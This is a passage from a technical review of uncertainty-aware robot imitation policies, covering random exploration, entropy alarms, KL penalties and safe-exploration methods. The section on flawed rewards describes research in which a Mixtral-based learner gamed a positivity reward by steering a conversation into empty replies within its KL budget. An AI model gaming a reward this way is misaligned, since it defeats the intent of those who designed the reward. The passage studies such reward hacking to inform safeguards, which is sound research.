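None of the HetStat experiments counted accidents, so the case for or against random action rests on theory and on experiments with other methods. That case depends largely on whether the agent can undo a mistake.

### Repeating a mistake

Suppose the arm is over the table's edge, where one of its four movements brings it back and the other three leave it where it is. If the policy always chooses the same movement, the arm either returns at once or never returns, whereas choosing at random eventually brings it back.

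Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, found this kind of failure in a trained agent. They turned FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, into a guessing game. The agent sees one image and guesses its label until it is right or has used 20 guesses, and it loses a point for each wrong guess. They trained an agent on 10,000 images with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns to take the action with the highest estimated value. If its first guess about a new image was wrong, the agent repeated that guess until the game ended. It scored worse than a variant that guessed at random after its first mistake and another that tried the labels from most to least likely.

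On a new image, the training data leave several answers possible. The agent's task is the same as if someone had drawn the right answer from these possibilities and hidden it. Ghosh and colleagues call this task an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observed Markov decision process) is a task in which the agent can't observe everything that matters, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an agent's expected score on new cases equals its expected score in the epistemic POMDP, provided the possibilities have the right weights. The best policy for such a task usually needs memory, and the best policy without memory may have to be random.

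HetStat has no memory of earlier actions, so the second result applies. Let p(a) be the probability that movement a works. A policy that chooses a with probability π(a) makes on average 1/π(a) − 1 wrong movements before it first tries a. The average over all movements, weighted by p(a), is Σ p(a)/π(a) − 1, which is smallest when π(a) is proportional to √p(a). The table uses p = 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04.

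| Policy | Probability of each movement | Average number of wrong movements |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely movement | 1, 0, 0, 0 | never returns in 36% of cases |
| Uniform | 0.25 each | 3 |
| In proportion to p | 0.64, 0.16, 0.16, 0.04 | 3 |
| In proportion to √p | 0.44, 0.22, 0.22, 0.11 | 2.24 |
| Most likely first, never repeating | needs memory | 0.6 |

The uniform policy does nearly as well as the best memoryless policy, and choosing movements in proportion to their chance of being right is no better than choosing uniformly. An arm with a memory of what it had tried would make a fifth as many wrong movements.

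All this assumes that a wrong movement wastes one step and changes nothing else. Another example from Ghosh and colleagues drops that assumption. An agent is in one of two equally likely environments. One action earns 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, another does the reverse, and staying put earns 0 in both. Either active choice earns −0.5 on average, and a uniform choice among all three earns −0.33. Staying put isn't the best action in either environment, but it is the best choice for an agent that doesn't know which one it is in. An uncertain agent therefore has reason to avoid committing to a risky guess, but not always to act at random.

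### Exploring mazes

Ghosh and colleagues built their analysis into a method called LEEP. They tested it on Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, in which an agent trains on 200 levels and then plays new ones. LEEP trains four policies on overlapping sets of levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy, which keeps every action that at least one of the four favours. The combined policy is therefore more random where the four disagree. It scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard algorithm that trains a single policy, in three of the four games tested. With only 50 training mazes, PPO did worse on new mazes than the random policy it started from, but LEEP did not.

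*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) compares random action with a more purposeful response to disagreement among policies. Its method, ExpGen, trains ten ordinary policies and a separate exploration policy. In the Maze game, the agent follows the ordinary policies if at least six of them agree, and otherwise follows the exploration policy for a few steps. The table shows average scores on new mazes, where the maximum is 10 and the benchmark treats 5 as trivial performance.

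| Method | Score in Maze |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| Ten policies, with a random action when they disagree | 6.2 |
| LEEP | 6.6 |
| ExpGen | 8.3 |

Acting randomly on disagreement raised the score by 0.6, while learned exploration raised it by 2.7. Zisselman and colleagues use "maximum entropy" to describe the states their exploration policy visits, not its actions. The policy earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already seen in the episode, and its memory lets it do this while acting almost deterministically. Their result therefore supports exploring in unfamiliar states, but only weakly supports choosing actions uniformly at random, as a HetStat policy does.

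A wrong turn in a maze only wastes time. Exploration seems to have helped less in other games, judging by their settings. In five of the 16 games, including the space shooters StarPilot and BossFight, Zisselman and colleagues set the agreement threshold at one policy out of ten, which a single policy always meets, so the exploration policy never took over. The researchers also warn that an agent should limit the risk of its exploration where a wrong action can lead to disaster.

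### When harm is final

Suppose each random command over the table's edge has a 5% chance of causing irreversible harm, such as a broken joint. The chance of harm within n steps is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ. An ordinary clone that is confidently wrong with probability 30% has a 30% chance of causing harm, assuming it always causes harm when wrong and never when right.

| Steps in the unfamiliar state | Random policy | Fixed policy |
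|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 6 | 26.5% | 30% |
| 7 | 30.2% | 30% |
| 20 | 64% | 30% |
| 50 | 92% | 30% |

The fixed policy is safer from the seventh step on, because it takes its risk once while the random policy takes a new risk at every step. This threshold stays the same when the agent visits several unfamiliar places. Suppose the fixed policy has a new 30% chance of being wrong on each visit. Over a visit of n steps, the chance of avoiding harm is 0.95ⁿ for the random policy and 0.7 for the fixed policy. Repeated visits of the same length raise both chances to the same power, so whichever policy is safer over one visit is also safer over several.

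The real arm in the experiment by Scherer and colleagues took about 30 steps a second, so seven steps would take it about a quarter of a second. A 5% risk per step would be extreme at that speed. With a risk of 0.1% per step, the fixed policy becomes safer only from step 357, after about 12 seconds.

The risk depends on the robot. Under a uniform distribution, each motor has a 10% chance of receiving a command above 90% of full strength in either direction. With seven independent motors, the chance that at least one receives such a command is 52% at every step. If a command that strong were dangerous no matter which joint received it, more than half of all random actions would be dangerous.

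The table also assumes that the arm stays in the unfamiliar state for all n steps. If each random movement has a 5% chance of harm and a separate chance r of bringing the arm back, the total chance of harm is 0.05/(0.05 + r). That is 17% if r is 25%, as in the example with four movements, and 50% if r is 5%. The clone's chance of harm is 30%, so random action is safer only if r is above about 12%. An arm with seven joints probably has few movements that lead straight back.

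The random policy does better when accidents are reversible. Suppose a wrong clone has an accident at every step because it keeps repeating its error, while the random policy has one in 5% of steps. If the operator can repair all the damage, only the number of accidents matters. Over 20 steps, the random policy averages one accident, and a clone that may be right or wrong averages six. If some accidents are irreversible, the chances of having at least one of these within 20 steps are as follows.

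| Share of accidents that are final | Random policy | Fixed policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 35% | 30% | 30% |
| 100% | 64% | 30% |

In this example, random action is safer as long as fewer than about 35% of accidents are irreversible. The share is well below that for a robot that drops foam blocks onto a mat, and probably above it for one that handles glass over a stone floor.

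### Fresh noise at every step

The published HetStat policies explore slowly during practice because they draw a new, independent latent action at every step. If a full-strength command moves the gripper by 1 mm, 100 independent uniform commands typically move it only 5.8 mm, because most of them cancel out. Drawing one command and holding it for 100 steps typically moves it 58 mm. Independent commands would typically need 10,000 steps to move it that far, because the distance they cover grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

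Ghosh and colleagues show the same weakness in a sequence of decisions. An agent chooses left or right ten times, and the reward is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. An agent that picks a direction at random and keeps to it finds the reward in half of its attempts. An agent that chooses at random every time succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. If an agent departs from its first direction in just 10% of the later choices, it succeeds 19% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues use this example to prove that a policy with some randomness in every state can do hardly better than a uniformly random one. HetStat has an advantage over a general entropy bonus because it is meant to be random only in unfamiliar states, but it has the same problem when all ten choices fall in such states.

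Independent noise also strains hardware. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tried it on a robot neck moved by tendons. They had to stop early because the rapidly changing commands were damaging the tendons and would have broken them.

Continuity cost measures jerkiness, from 0 for a constant command to 100 for one that jumps between its limits at every step. In four simulated walking tasks, SAC with independent noise, the type of policy that damaged the tendons, had average costs between 3.6 and 5.1 during training. Independent uniform commands would have a cost of 16.7, so a HetStat policy that had fully returned to its prior would move much more jerkily.

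Raffin and colleagues' remedy, generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE), makes the noise depend on the state. The noise is a weighted sum of the features in the policy's last hidden layer. gSDE draws the weights at random and keeps them for a set number of steps, so similar states get similar noise until the next draw. The table shows the average return, with the continuity cost in parentheses.

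| Task | New noise at every step | New weights every 8 steps | New weights every episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,994 (4.8) | 2,850 (4.1) | 2,741 (3.1) |
| Ant | 3,394 (5.1) | 3,459 (3.9) | 3,044 (2.6) |
| Hopper | 2,434 (3.6) | 2,646 (2.4) | 2,503 (1.8) |
| Walker2D | 2,225 (3.6) | 2,341 (2.5) | 2,267 (2.2) |

Drawing new weights every eight steps made the movement smoother on all four tasks and lowered the return only on HalfCheetah. On the real neck, two hours of training with gSDE produced a controller about as accurate as an existing one based on a physical model, with average errors below 3 mm and 3 degrees.

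A HetStat policy could explore in a similar way, because Watson and colleagues define it through a distribution over its last-layer weights. The robot would draw one set of weights per episode and calculate all its latent actions from them. The latent action in any single state would have the same distribution as before, so commands over the table's edge would still be close to uniform across episodes, but they would change smoothly within each episode. With a squared-exponential kernel and a length-scale of 5 cm, the latent actions in two unfamiliar states 1 mm apart have a correlation of 0.9998. Near the demonstrations, every draw would stay close to the expert's command. HetStat's bounded features would also limit the size of the noise, whereas gSDE's noise can grow far from the data if it uses ReLU features.

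This would be safer if the danger came from single violent commands, because fewer draws mean fewer chances of a bad one. With a 5% risk per draw and new weights every eight steps, 20 steps involve three draws and a 14% chance of harm, compared with 64% for independent commands. Consistent exploration is worse when the danger comes from moving too far. In the example with 1 mm movements, an arm 3 cm from the table's edge almost never reaches it within 100 steps of independent noise, but a held command takes it there 35% of the time.

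### Entropy as a goal and entropy as a default

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning methods, such as SAC, reward a policy for randomness throughout training. Two 2025 papers appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether this makes the trained policy safer.

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, find that seeking entropy can keep a policy away from danger. If a policy takes only safe actions, its entropy is at most ln 4 (1.39 nats) in a state with four safe actions, and at most ln 3 (1.10 nats) if one of the four would take it over a cliff. A policy that seeks entropy over the whole task therefore tends to avoid states with few safe actions. In a small grid world, the most likely path moved further from the cliff as the temperature rose, but took longer to reach the goal.

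Real learners don't know in advance which actions are safe, so Massiani and colleagues replace the ban on unsafe actions with a penalty for failure. They prove that with a large enough penalty, the policy's most likely action is always safe wherever a safe action exists. The random policy is never completely safe, because it gives every action some probability. The penalty also has to grow with the temperature. Suppose four actions are equally good except that one incurs a failure penalty of 10. At a temperature of 1, the policy takes that action about once in 66,000 attempts, but at 10 it takes it 11% of the time.

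They then trained SAC agents to balance a pendulum and to hop on one leg, and tested each policy's most likely actions with random disturbances added. Agents trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger disturbances and were more cautious. The pendulum stayed closer to upright instead of leaning towards the rewarded angle, and some hoppers learned to stand still.

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, give an example in which seeking entropy leads an agent to choose a bad state. Half of the range of first actions leads to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, the middle tenth of the action range earns 1 and everything else earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The agent should choose the good state. But to succeed there, it must keep its actions within a tenth of the range, which limits its entropy to −1.61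 nats, while in the bad state it can act uniformly at random and have an entropy of 0.69 nats. With entropy included, at a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the good state is worth −0.62 and the bad one −0.30. SAC learned to choose the bad state, while PPO, which did not add entropy to the value of a state in this way, learned to choose the good one.

Zhang and colleagues found similar errors in simulated control tasks. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, but better on three other tasks. When the vehicle was about to leave its track, SAC overvalued states further off the track because the policy could act more randomly there, and it steered away from the track, while PPO braked and steered back.

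The two papers are compatible. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the maximum-entropy objective favours the bad state because it has many equally poor actions and the penalty for ending up there is too small relative to the temperature. Raising the penalty from 1 to more than about 1.3, or lowering the temperature below about 0.86, makes the good state preferable. Seeking entropy therefore promotes safety only if the reward penalises failure heavily enough relative to the temperature.

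An agent that seeks entropy during training learns which states leave it few safe actions, usually by failing in some of them, and the trained policy then avoids these states. HetStat acts randomly only because the features are unfamiliar, so its entropy reflects no knowledge of which actions are safe and does nothing to keep the arm from approaching the table's edge. Findings about the robustness of maximum-entropy learning therefore don't apply to a cloned HetStat policy.

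When HetStat is the reference policy for further learning, the KL penalty acts as an entropy bonus in unfamiliar states. This has one advantage over an entropy bonus in every state. If the demonstrations cover the good state in the example, the reference already concentrates on the right tenth of the range, and the learner can copy it without a penalty. The good state is then worth 0.99 and the bad one at most −0.99 at any temperature. If the demonstrations don't cover the good state, the reference is uniform there, and the precise action has the same disadvantage as in SAC. The protective effect Massiani and colleagues describe could also appear in unfamiliar states, but it needs a penalty for failure, and the tasks Palenicek and colleagues used rewarded only success.

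### A flawed reward

A KL penalty can also restrain a learner whose reward is flawed. Suppose the arm earns its reward for clearing the table, and knocking the cup onto the floor counts as clearing it. The demonstrators never did this, so the penalty should discourage it, but it barely does when the reference is uniform. With ten possible actions, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution is at most ln 10, or about 2.3, which a policy reaches by always taking the same action. The penalty therefore can't exceed α ln 10 per step, which is 0.023 at a temperature α of 0.01.

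With continuous commands, the penalty has no such maximum, but it is still much smaller in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. Suppose that near the demonstrations the reference has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and that knocking the cup away takes a command of −0.7. Ignoring the tanh function, a learner that gives this command with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a KL divergence of 200 from the reference, so at a temperature of 0.01 the penalty is 2.0 per step. In an unfamiliar state where the reference has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.9, the divergence is 2.7 and the penalty is 0.027. The weaker penalty lets the learner improve on the clone in unfamiliar states, but it also lets the learner exploit errors in the reward.

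Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this is a general problem with reference policies whose probabilities reflect their uncertainty. They study a Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of every computer program that might describe the demonstrator and gives more weight to shorter programs. In an unprecedented situation, the imitator must assign some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because the data haven't ruled them out.

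Cohen and colleagues' proof takes any program that predicts the demonstrator and adds a clause that makes it maximise the flawed reward after some event that has never happened. Until the event, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. If the clause adds Δ bits to the program, the longer program keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. Once the event happens, a learner can follow the clause for a total penalty of about Δ bits, however long it continues. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and they prove that this effect is extremely slow.

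They also tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. The learner played a teacher in a conversation and received more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. It had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, measured against the original model, for a whole conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, it used much of the budget early to establish a pattern of empty replies. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5 each time. After a few empty replies, the original model predicted more of them, so continuing used very little of the budget. An automated judge preferred this learner's conversations to the original model's in only 11% of comparisons.

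A HetStat reference, by contrast, responds only to the current state, so the learner can't change its predictions by establishing a pattern. Every deterministic choice adds to the KL divergence, and with ten actions and a uniform reference, the total over 256 steps would be 589 nats, far beyond either budget. A limit on the total KL divergence could therefore restrain a learner that stays in unfamiliar states for long. XQCfD instead penalises each step, and at 0.023 a step, the penalty over 256 steps is only 5.9. If the flawed reward is larger than that, or reaches that amount after a few steps, the penalty won't prevent the behaviour.

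A learner can have a small KL divergence from the clone but a large one from the expert. For example, if the expert never opens the gripper in mid-air but the clone does so 1% of the time, a learner that copies the clone exactly has zero KL divergence from the clone and infinite KL divergence from the expert.

The talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* gives a more favourable view of reference policies. It presents a lower bound on the improvement in the true reward, equal to the improvement in the flawed reward minus a term for the distance from the reference policy. A learner that increases this bound provably does better than the reference, and the resulting method outperformed existing forms of regularisation in five test environments. This is compatible with the concern of Cohen and colleagues, which is the gap between the reference and the people it imitates.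 The bound also offers little reassurance over the table's edge, because the reference acts at random there and doing better than that is a very low standard.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The pessimistic imitator gives them 0.1 and 0.4, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.5. If one of the plausible models is correct, a learner is at least as close to the demonstrator as it is to this imitator. The calculation is intractable, and nobody has yet found a practical approximation that keeps the guarantee. Still, the proposal shows that a reference policy can make every action less likely under uncertainty, whereas HetStat makes them all about equally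 likely.

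## Safe defaults and entropy as a warning

With stationary features, the engineer can choose what the policy defaults to in unfamiliar states, such as braking the arm or holding it still instead of taking near-uniform actions. A rise in the policy's entropy could also be used as a signal for the robot to stop or call for help. But a policy that defaults to one narrow command does not become more random in unfamiliar states, so its entropy gives no warning.

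### Choosing the default

In HetStat, the latent action returns to a mean of zero because the last layer's weights have a prior mean of zero. Adding a constant m₀ moves the default:

z(s) = m₀ + wᵀφ(s).

For a vehicle that brakes at a command of −0.8, m₀ would be artanh(−0.8), or about −1.10. Training then fits the weights only to the difference between the expert's latent action and braking. A smaller starting value for the covariance matrix Σ narrows the default. With a latent standard deviation of 0.05 around zero, about 95% of commands in unfamiliar states lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

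In an exact Gaussian process, a narrow prior would also weaken the imitation. With a prior variance of 0.0025 and a noise variance of 0.01, the model's mean at a recorded state is 20% of the demonstrated action. HetStat can largely avoid this because its loss trains the mean on squared error alone.

A narrow default affects later learning more than a broad one does. In the earlier example of KL-regularised learning over the table's edge, the critic's best command was −0.5 and the temperature was 0.01. A narrow reference centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05, gives a new mean command of −0.10, compared with −0.49 for the broad reference. The arm therefore makes smaller movements with the narrow reference, which helps if the critic is wrong but delays the arm's return if the critic is right.

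The coherent reward works poorly with a narrow default. Watson and colleagues need the clone to match p, the distribution in the reward's denominator, outside the data, so p would have to be narrow too. A demonstrated latent action of 1 would then lie 20 standard deviations from the centre of p and earn a reward of about 200, compared with about 3.6 when p is uniform (with α = 1 and a clone whose standard deviation is 0.05).

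A constant output also can't make the arm retrace its path, because the right command depends on where the arm has just been. Retracing would need a separate controller that records the path.

### What a zero command does

A robot that executes the mean of an ordinary HetStat policy already defaults to a command near zero in unfamiliar states. In the example with one demonstration, the command falls from 0.76 at the recorded position to 0.54 at one length-scale away, 0.13 at two and 0.01 at three. The latent variance rises over the same distance, so the robot can act on the mean and use the variance as a warning.

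However, zero is only the middle of the command range, and it doesn't always stop the robot.

| What the command sets | Effect of zero | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Change in position | the target stays where it is | the arm may sag, or block something that is moving |
| Absolute position | each joint moves to the middle of its range | the arm may sweep across the table |
| Velocity | the joints stop | a walking robot may freeze in mid-stride and fall |
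| Torque | the motors stop pushing | a raised arm may drop, and a moving one coasts |

An arm can sag under position-change control if the controller measures each change from the arm's actual position instead of from the last target. If the load pulls the arm 0.1 mm below its target at every step, and the controller runs at 20 steps a second, the arm sinks 2 mm a second while the command is "no change". Under torque control, the arm can fall fast. For example, the free end of a horizontal rod with a frictionless hinge drops about 7 cm in the first tenth of a second. Gravity compensation, which adds the torque needed to carry the arm's weight, prevents this fall but doesn't stop an arm that is already moving.

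The gripper needs its own default. If −1 means open and 1 means closed, zero means half open, which could drop the cup. The range also matters for vehicles. In *SafeTAC*, Kim, Heo and Oh control a wheeled robot by setting its forward and turning speeds. They don't let it reverse because its sensor doesn't cover the area behind it. If an engineer rescaled the forward speed to a range of −1 to 1, a command of zero would drive the robot at half its top speed.

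Even where a zero command holds the arm still, the arm may never move again, because its state stops changing and the policy keeps giving the same command. Holding still therefore works best with an alarm that calls someone to help.

### Entropy as a trigger

The simplest alarm compares the policy's entropy with a threshold. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) divides the entropy by its maximum, log |A| for |A| possible actions, so the result lies between 0 and 1. When the result exceeds a fixed threshold, the agent queries a large vision-language model for an action and carries it out. Otherwise, it samples from its own policy. In the earlier table of arm positions, this normalised entropy is 0.23 above the cup, 0.41 to the left of it, 0 with the gripper around it and 1 over the table's edge. With any threshold between 0.41 and 1, the arm would query the model only over the edge.

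A trained network separates familiar from unfamiliar states less cleanly. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested an entropy detector called PEOC on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. They trained 40 agents with PPO, each on four levels, and kept the eight that reached the maximum score. For each of these eight, they compared entropy across about 20,000 test states from the training levels and new levels. The table gives the median chance that a state from a new level had higher entropy than one from a training level, where 0.5 means entropy is uninformative.

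| Detector | Median score |
|---|---|
| Policy entropy after the first training update | 0.74 |
| SO-GAAL, trained on artificial outliers | 0.69 |
| MO-GAAL, a variant with several outlier generators | 0.65 |
| Autoencoder, which flags images it reconstructs badly | 0.65 |
| Policy entropy after full training | 0.63 |

The fully trained policy was the worst at detecting unfamiliar states, with scores from 0.52 to 0.76. Sedlmeier and colleagues had expected entropy to work because training makes an agent less random in the states it practises on, which implies that the fully trained policy should have been the best detector. They suggest that the network first learns general features of the game's images and later keeps only those that help it score points. To get better detection, an engineer would have to run an almost untrained copy of the policy alongside the real one.

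HetStat's design should make entropy a better detector of unfamiliar states than it is in PEOC's ordinary network, but no published test appears to have measured how well HetStat's entropy detects them.

Entropy has done poorly at predicting failure in large robot policies. *SAFE* (2025) tested failure detectors on tasks not used to train them. The average entropy of the action tokens scored 0.50 for OpenVLA and 0.59 for π0-FAST. A small network trained on the models' internal features from both successful and failed runs scored 0.73 for OpenVLA and 0.80 for π0-FAST. In some failures, the robot missed the object but still made the movements for placing it. The small network added less than a millisecond per step, whereas measuring the spread of ten sampled actions would have made π0 about 1.5 times slower.

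The newest results agree. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot asks an expert for help when its uncertainty passes a calibrated threshold. A learned uncertainty predictor balanced success against the number of requests better than action entropy did, with both thresholds calibrated the same way.

An alarm also has to lead to the right kind of help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) distinguishes an unclear instruction, which the user can clarify, from a policy that can't do the task, which needs retraining. High entropy doesn't indicate which problem has occurred. For example, an arm that has never learned to come back from the edge needs retraining, and asking the user which cup they meant won't help.

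### Ignorance and indifference

A policy's entropy is high when it has no data for a state, but also when many actions are equally good. If a robot arm is waiting in open space and the demonstrators moved it about freely there, a policy that imitates them well should act randomly there, however many demonstrations it has.

Disagreement between demonstrators has the same effect. Suppose a bottle stands in the arm's way, and half the demonstrators pass it on the left with a command of −0.8 and half on the right with 0.8. The best Gaussian fit has a latent mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.10, which gives the command an entropy of 0.64 nats, compared with 0.67 nats in an unfamiliar state with a latent standard deviation of 1. An entropy alarm would treat the two states almost alike, although the bottle state lies in the middle of the data. Executing the mean there would send the arm straight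 at the bottle or stop it in front.

Researchers call uncertainty from real variation in the right action aleatoric. A Bayesian model can separate it from epistemic uncertainty by modeling the uncertainty in its weights separately from the noise in the actions. With a prior variance of 1 and 100 demonstrations at the bottle, the weights contribute a variance of only 0.012 there, while the demonstrators' disagreement contributes 1.21. In an unfamiliar state, the weights contribute the full prior variance of 1. An alarm based only on the weights' variance would not go off at the bottle. HetStat has no separate noise term, so an engineer would have to add one.

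*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes the entropy of a single policy's predictions as "largely aleatoric". It compares entropy with scores based on how much two separately trained policies disagree, which measure ignorance more directly.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) keeps entropy but combines it with a test of novelty. Its detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only if recent observations look unfamiliar and recent actions have high entropy. It can therefore ignore a new scene that the policy handles well, as well as indecision in a familiar one. FIPER measures novelty by training one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on successful runs. A large copying error indicates an unfamiliar observation. It measures entropy by drawing many action sequences and counting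 how they spread over bins. Two sharp groups of actions, one on each side of the bottle, fill only two bins, so their entropy is low even though their variance is high.

Reinforcement learning changes what entropy indicates, because a policy trained with an entropy bonus becomes uniform wherever its critic gives all actions the same value, even in states it has visited thousands of times. In XQCfD, the frozen reference policy would be a more stable detector of unfamiliar states than the learning policy. But it would only detect distance from the demonstrations, so it would keep raising alarms in states the robot had since mastered.

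### Setting the threshold

Suppose an arm's normalised entropy follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in familiar states, and one with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15 in unfamiliar states. Suppose also that 100 of every 10,000 steps are in unfamiliar states.

| Threshold | False alarms | Unfamiliar steps missed | Share of alarms that are correct |
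|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,571 | 9 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 225 | 25 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 13 | 50 | 79% |

The best of these thresholds depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is less than about 8 times as bad, 0.6 is best. If it is more than about 84 times as bad, 0.4 is best, although about 19 out of 20 alarms will then be false.

This imaginary detector is much better than PEOC. It scores an unfamiliar step higher than a familiar one with probability 0.95, compared with 0.74 for the early version of PEOC. If both groups have Gaussian scores with equal spread, a detector at 0.74 that catches 75% of unfamiliar states also raises an alarm in 41% of familiar ones. At 0.63, it raises an alarm in 58% of familiar states.

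False alarms also add up over a task. If the steps are independent, a false-alarm rate of 2.3% per step, as with the threshold of 0.5, gives a 99% chance of at least one false alarm in 200 familiar steps. Robot failure detectors therefore often use conformal prediction to control the false-alarm rate over a whole run. In the simplest version, the engineer records the highest score from each of several successful runs and sets the threshold near the top of that list. The highest score from a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so with ten earlier runs it has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding all of their scores. Römer and colleagues had ten runs for each of their two real-robot tasks, which is too few for a useful guarantee that the false-alarm rate per run is much below 9%.

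The guarantee limits false alarms in familiar conditions but not misses, since limiting misses would require data on failures. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on such detectors and studies whether training on deliberately altered examples makes them more reliable when conditions change.

Römer and colleagues' results on five tasks show the trade-off. The table applies their average rates to 100 runs, 10 of which fail.

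| Alarm rule | Failures caught (of 10) | False alarms (in 90 successes) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty and entropy, conformal band | 7 | 14 |
| Novelty and entropy, more sensitive threshold | 9 | 32 |
| Novelty or entropy, more sensitive threshold | 10 | 86 |

The more sensitive threshold gave the best balance between accuracy and early warning, but the guarantee on false alarms doesn't apply to it. The threshold type and the time window were also chosen by performance on the same tasks, so a new task may give worse results.

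An alarm can also come too late. In the example with one demonstration, the latent variance passes half its prior value 0.83 length-scales from the recorded position, which is about 4 cm for a length-scale of 5 cm and about 12 cm for one of 15 cm. If the table's edge is 10 cm away, an alarm set at that threshold with the 15 cm length-scale sounds only after the arm has crossed the edge. And if a person takes ten seconds to respond, a robot running at 30 steps a second must rely on its default alone for 300 steps.

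### Limiting harm during learning

An entropy alarm responds to unfamiliarity, whereas most safe exploration methods are designed to predict or limit harm directly. The main methods rely on different assumptions.

| Approach | Main assumption | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained exploration | the robot can measure a safety cost and afford some violations while learning | at best, a finished policy that stays near the cost limit |
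| Gaussian-process safe sets | a known safe starting region, and safety that varies smoothly | with high probability, no unsafe states during learning |
| Shields, also called safety filters | a model or critic that recognises unsafe actions | protection only as reliable as that model |
| Fallback and recovery policies | a policy that is safe from the moment it takes over | in the strongest versions, expected cost within a limit in every episode |

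**Constrained exploration.** *CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023) trains an agent, without giving it a task, to visit as wide a range of states as possible while limiting a safety cost. The method adjusts the balance between exploration and safety depending on whether the agent currently meets the limit, so it can respond to violations but doesn't rule them out.

Kim and colleagues limit the average cost of the worst outcomes and replace the usual entropy bonus with Tsallis entropy, which can reduce the probability of poor actions to zero. If two actions differ in value by 1 and the entropy weight is 0.25, ordinary entropy gives the worse action a probability of 1.8%, while Tsallis entropy with an index of 2 gives it zero. In their simulation of the wheeled robot, an index of 1.2 led to about 223,000 violations during training, compared with 385,000 for ordinary entropy. The trained policy completed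 ten runs on the real robot without a collision, while one standard method failed in eight of ten.

So the method produced a safe policy by letting the robot fail in simulation. A HetStat clone could give such training a better start, but it contains no information about costs, and its random actions in states outside the demonstrations would cause more violations.

**Safe sets.** A Gaussian process can also predict a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest hazard minus a required minimum. The robot enters a state only if a cautious estimate of the margin, the mean minus two standard deviations, is above zero. Suppose it measures a margin of 1 at one point, with the same kernel and noise as in the example with one demonstration. The cautious estimate is 0.79 there and falls to zero at a distance of 0.46 length-scales, or 2.3 cm if the length-scale is 5 cm. The robot can move up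 to that distance, measure again and extend the set of states it can enter.

HetStat and a safe set share much of their mathematics, but where variance is high, HetStat chooses actions more randomly, whereas a safe set excludes those states. This is because HetStat models the expert's action and the safe set models the danger. A stationary network could also estimate danger if an engineer added a second output for the safety margin and recorded margins during the demonstrations. Returning to the prior would then be cautious, because far from the data the prior mean minus two standard deviations would be 0 − 2 × 1 = −2, which counts as unsafe. Feature collapse could still make some unfamiliar states count as safe.

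Whether the smoothness assumption holds also depends on what is measured. The distance to the table's edge changes smoothly, but whether a dropped cup lands on the table changes abruptly at the edge. These methods can be hard to run, too. Wendl and colleagues note that an early version for continuous control needed a person to reset the system after each step and a grid over all states. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) is part of the continuing work to reduce the computation such methods need.

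A shield checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out. One version, which Kim and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work, draws actions from the policy until a safety critic accepts one. If 10% of commands to one motor are safe, a near-uniform policy finds a safe one after ten draws on average, while a clone that is confidently wrong may never find one. But if seven motors each need a command from a particular tenth of their range, the average rises to ten million draws.

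The critic's errors also matter more when most proposals are unsafe. Suppose it accepts every safe action and wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe ones. If 99% of proposals are safe, about 0.05% of accepted actions are unsafe. If only 10% of proposals are safe, about 31% of accepted actions are unsafe. A random policy therefore relies on the shield most in unfamiliar states, where a learned critic is least likely to be accurate.

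Some methods avoid the search by assuming that an emergency stop is always available. Wendl and colleagues call this assumption restrictive because the stop must in effect freeze time in any state, and a zero command rarely does that.

**Fallback policies.** Wendl and colleagues start with a cautious policy from a simulator or existing data. Before each action, their method SOOPER adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. If the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 4, a robot may explore when the estimate is 5 but not when it is 7. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty about how the world will respond, so the cautious policy takes over sooner where the robot's model is poor.

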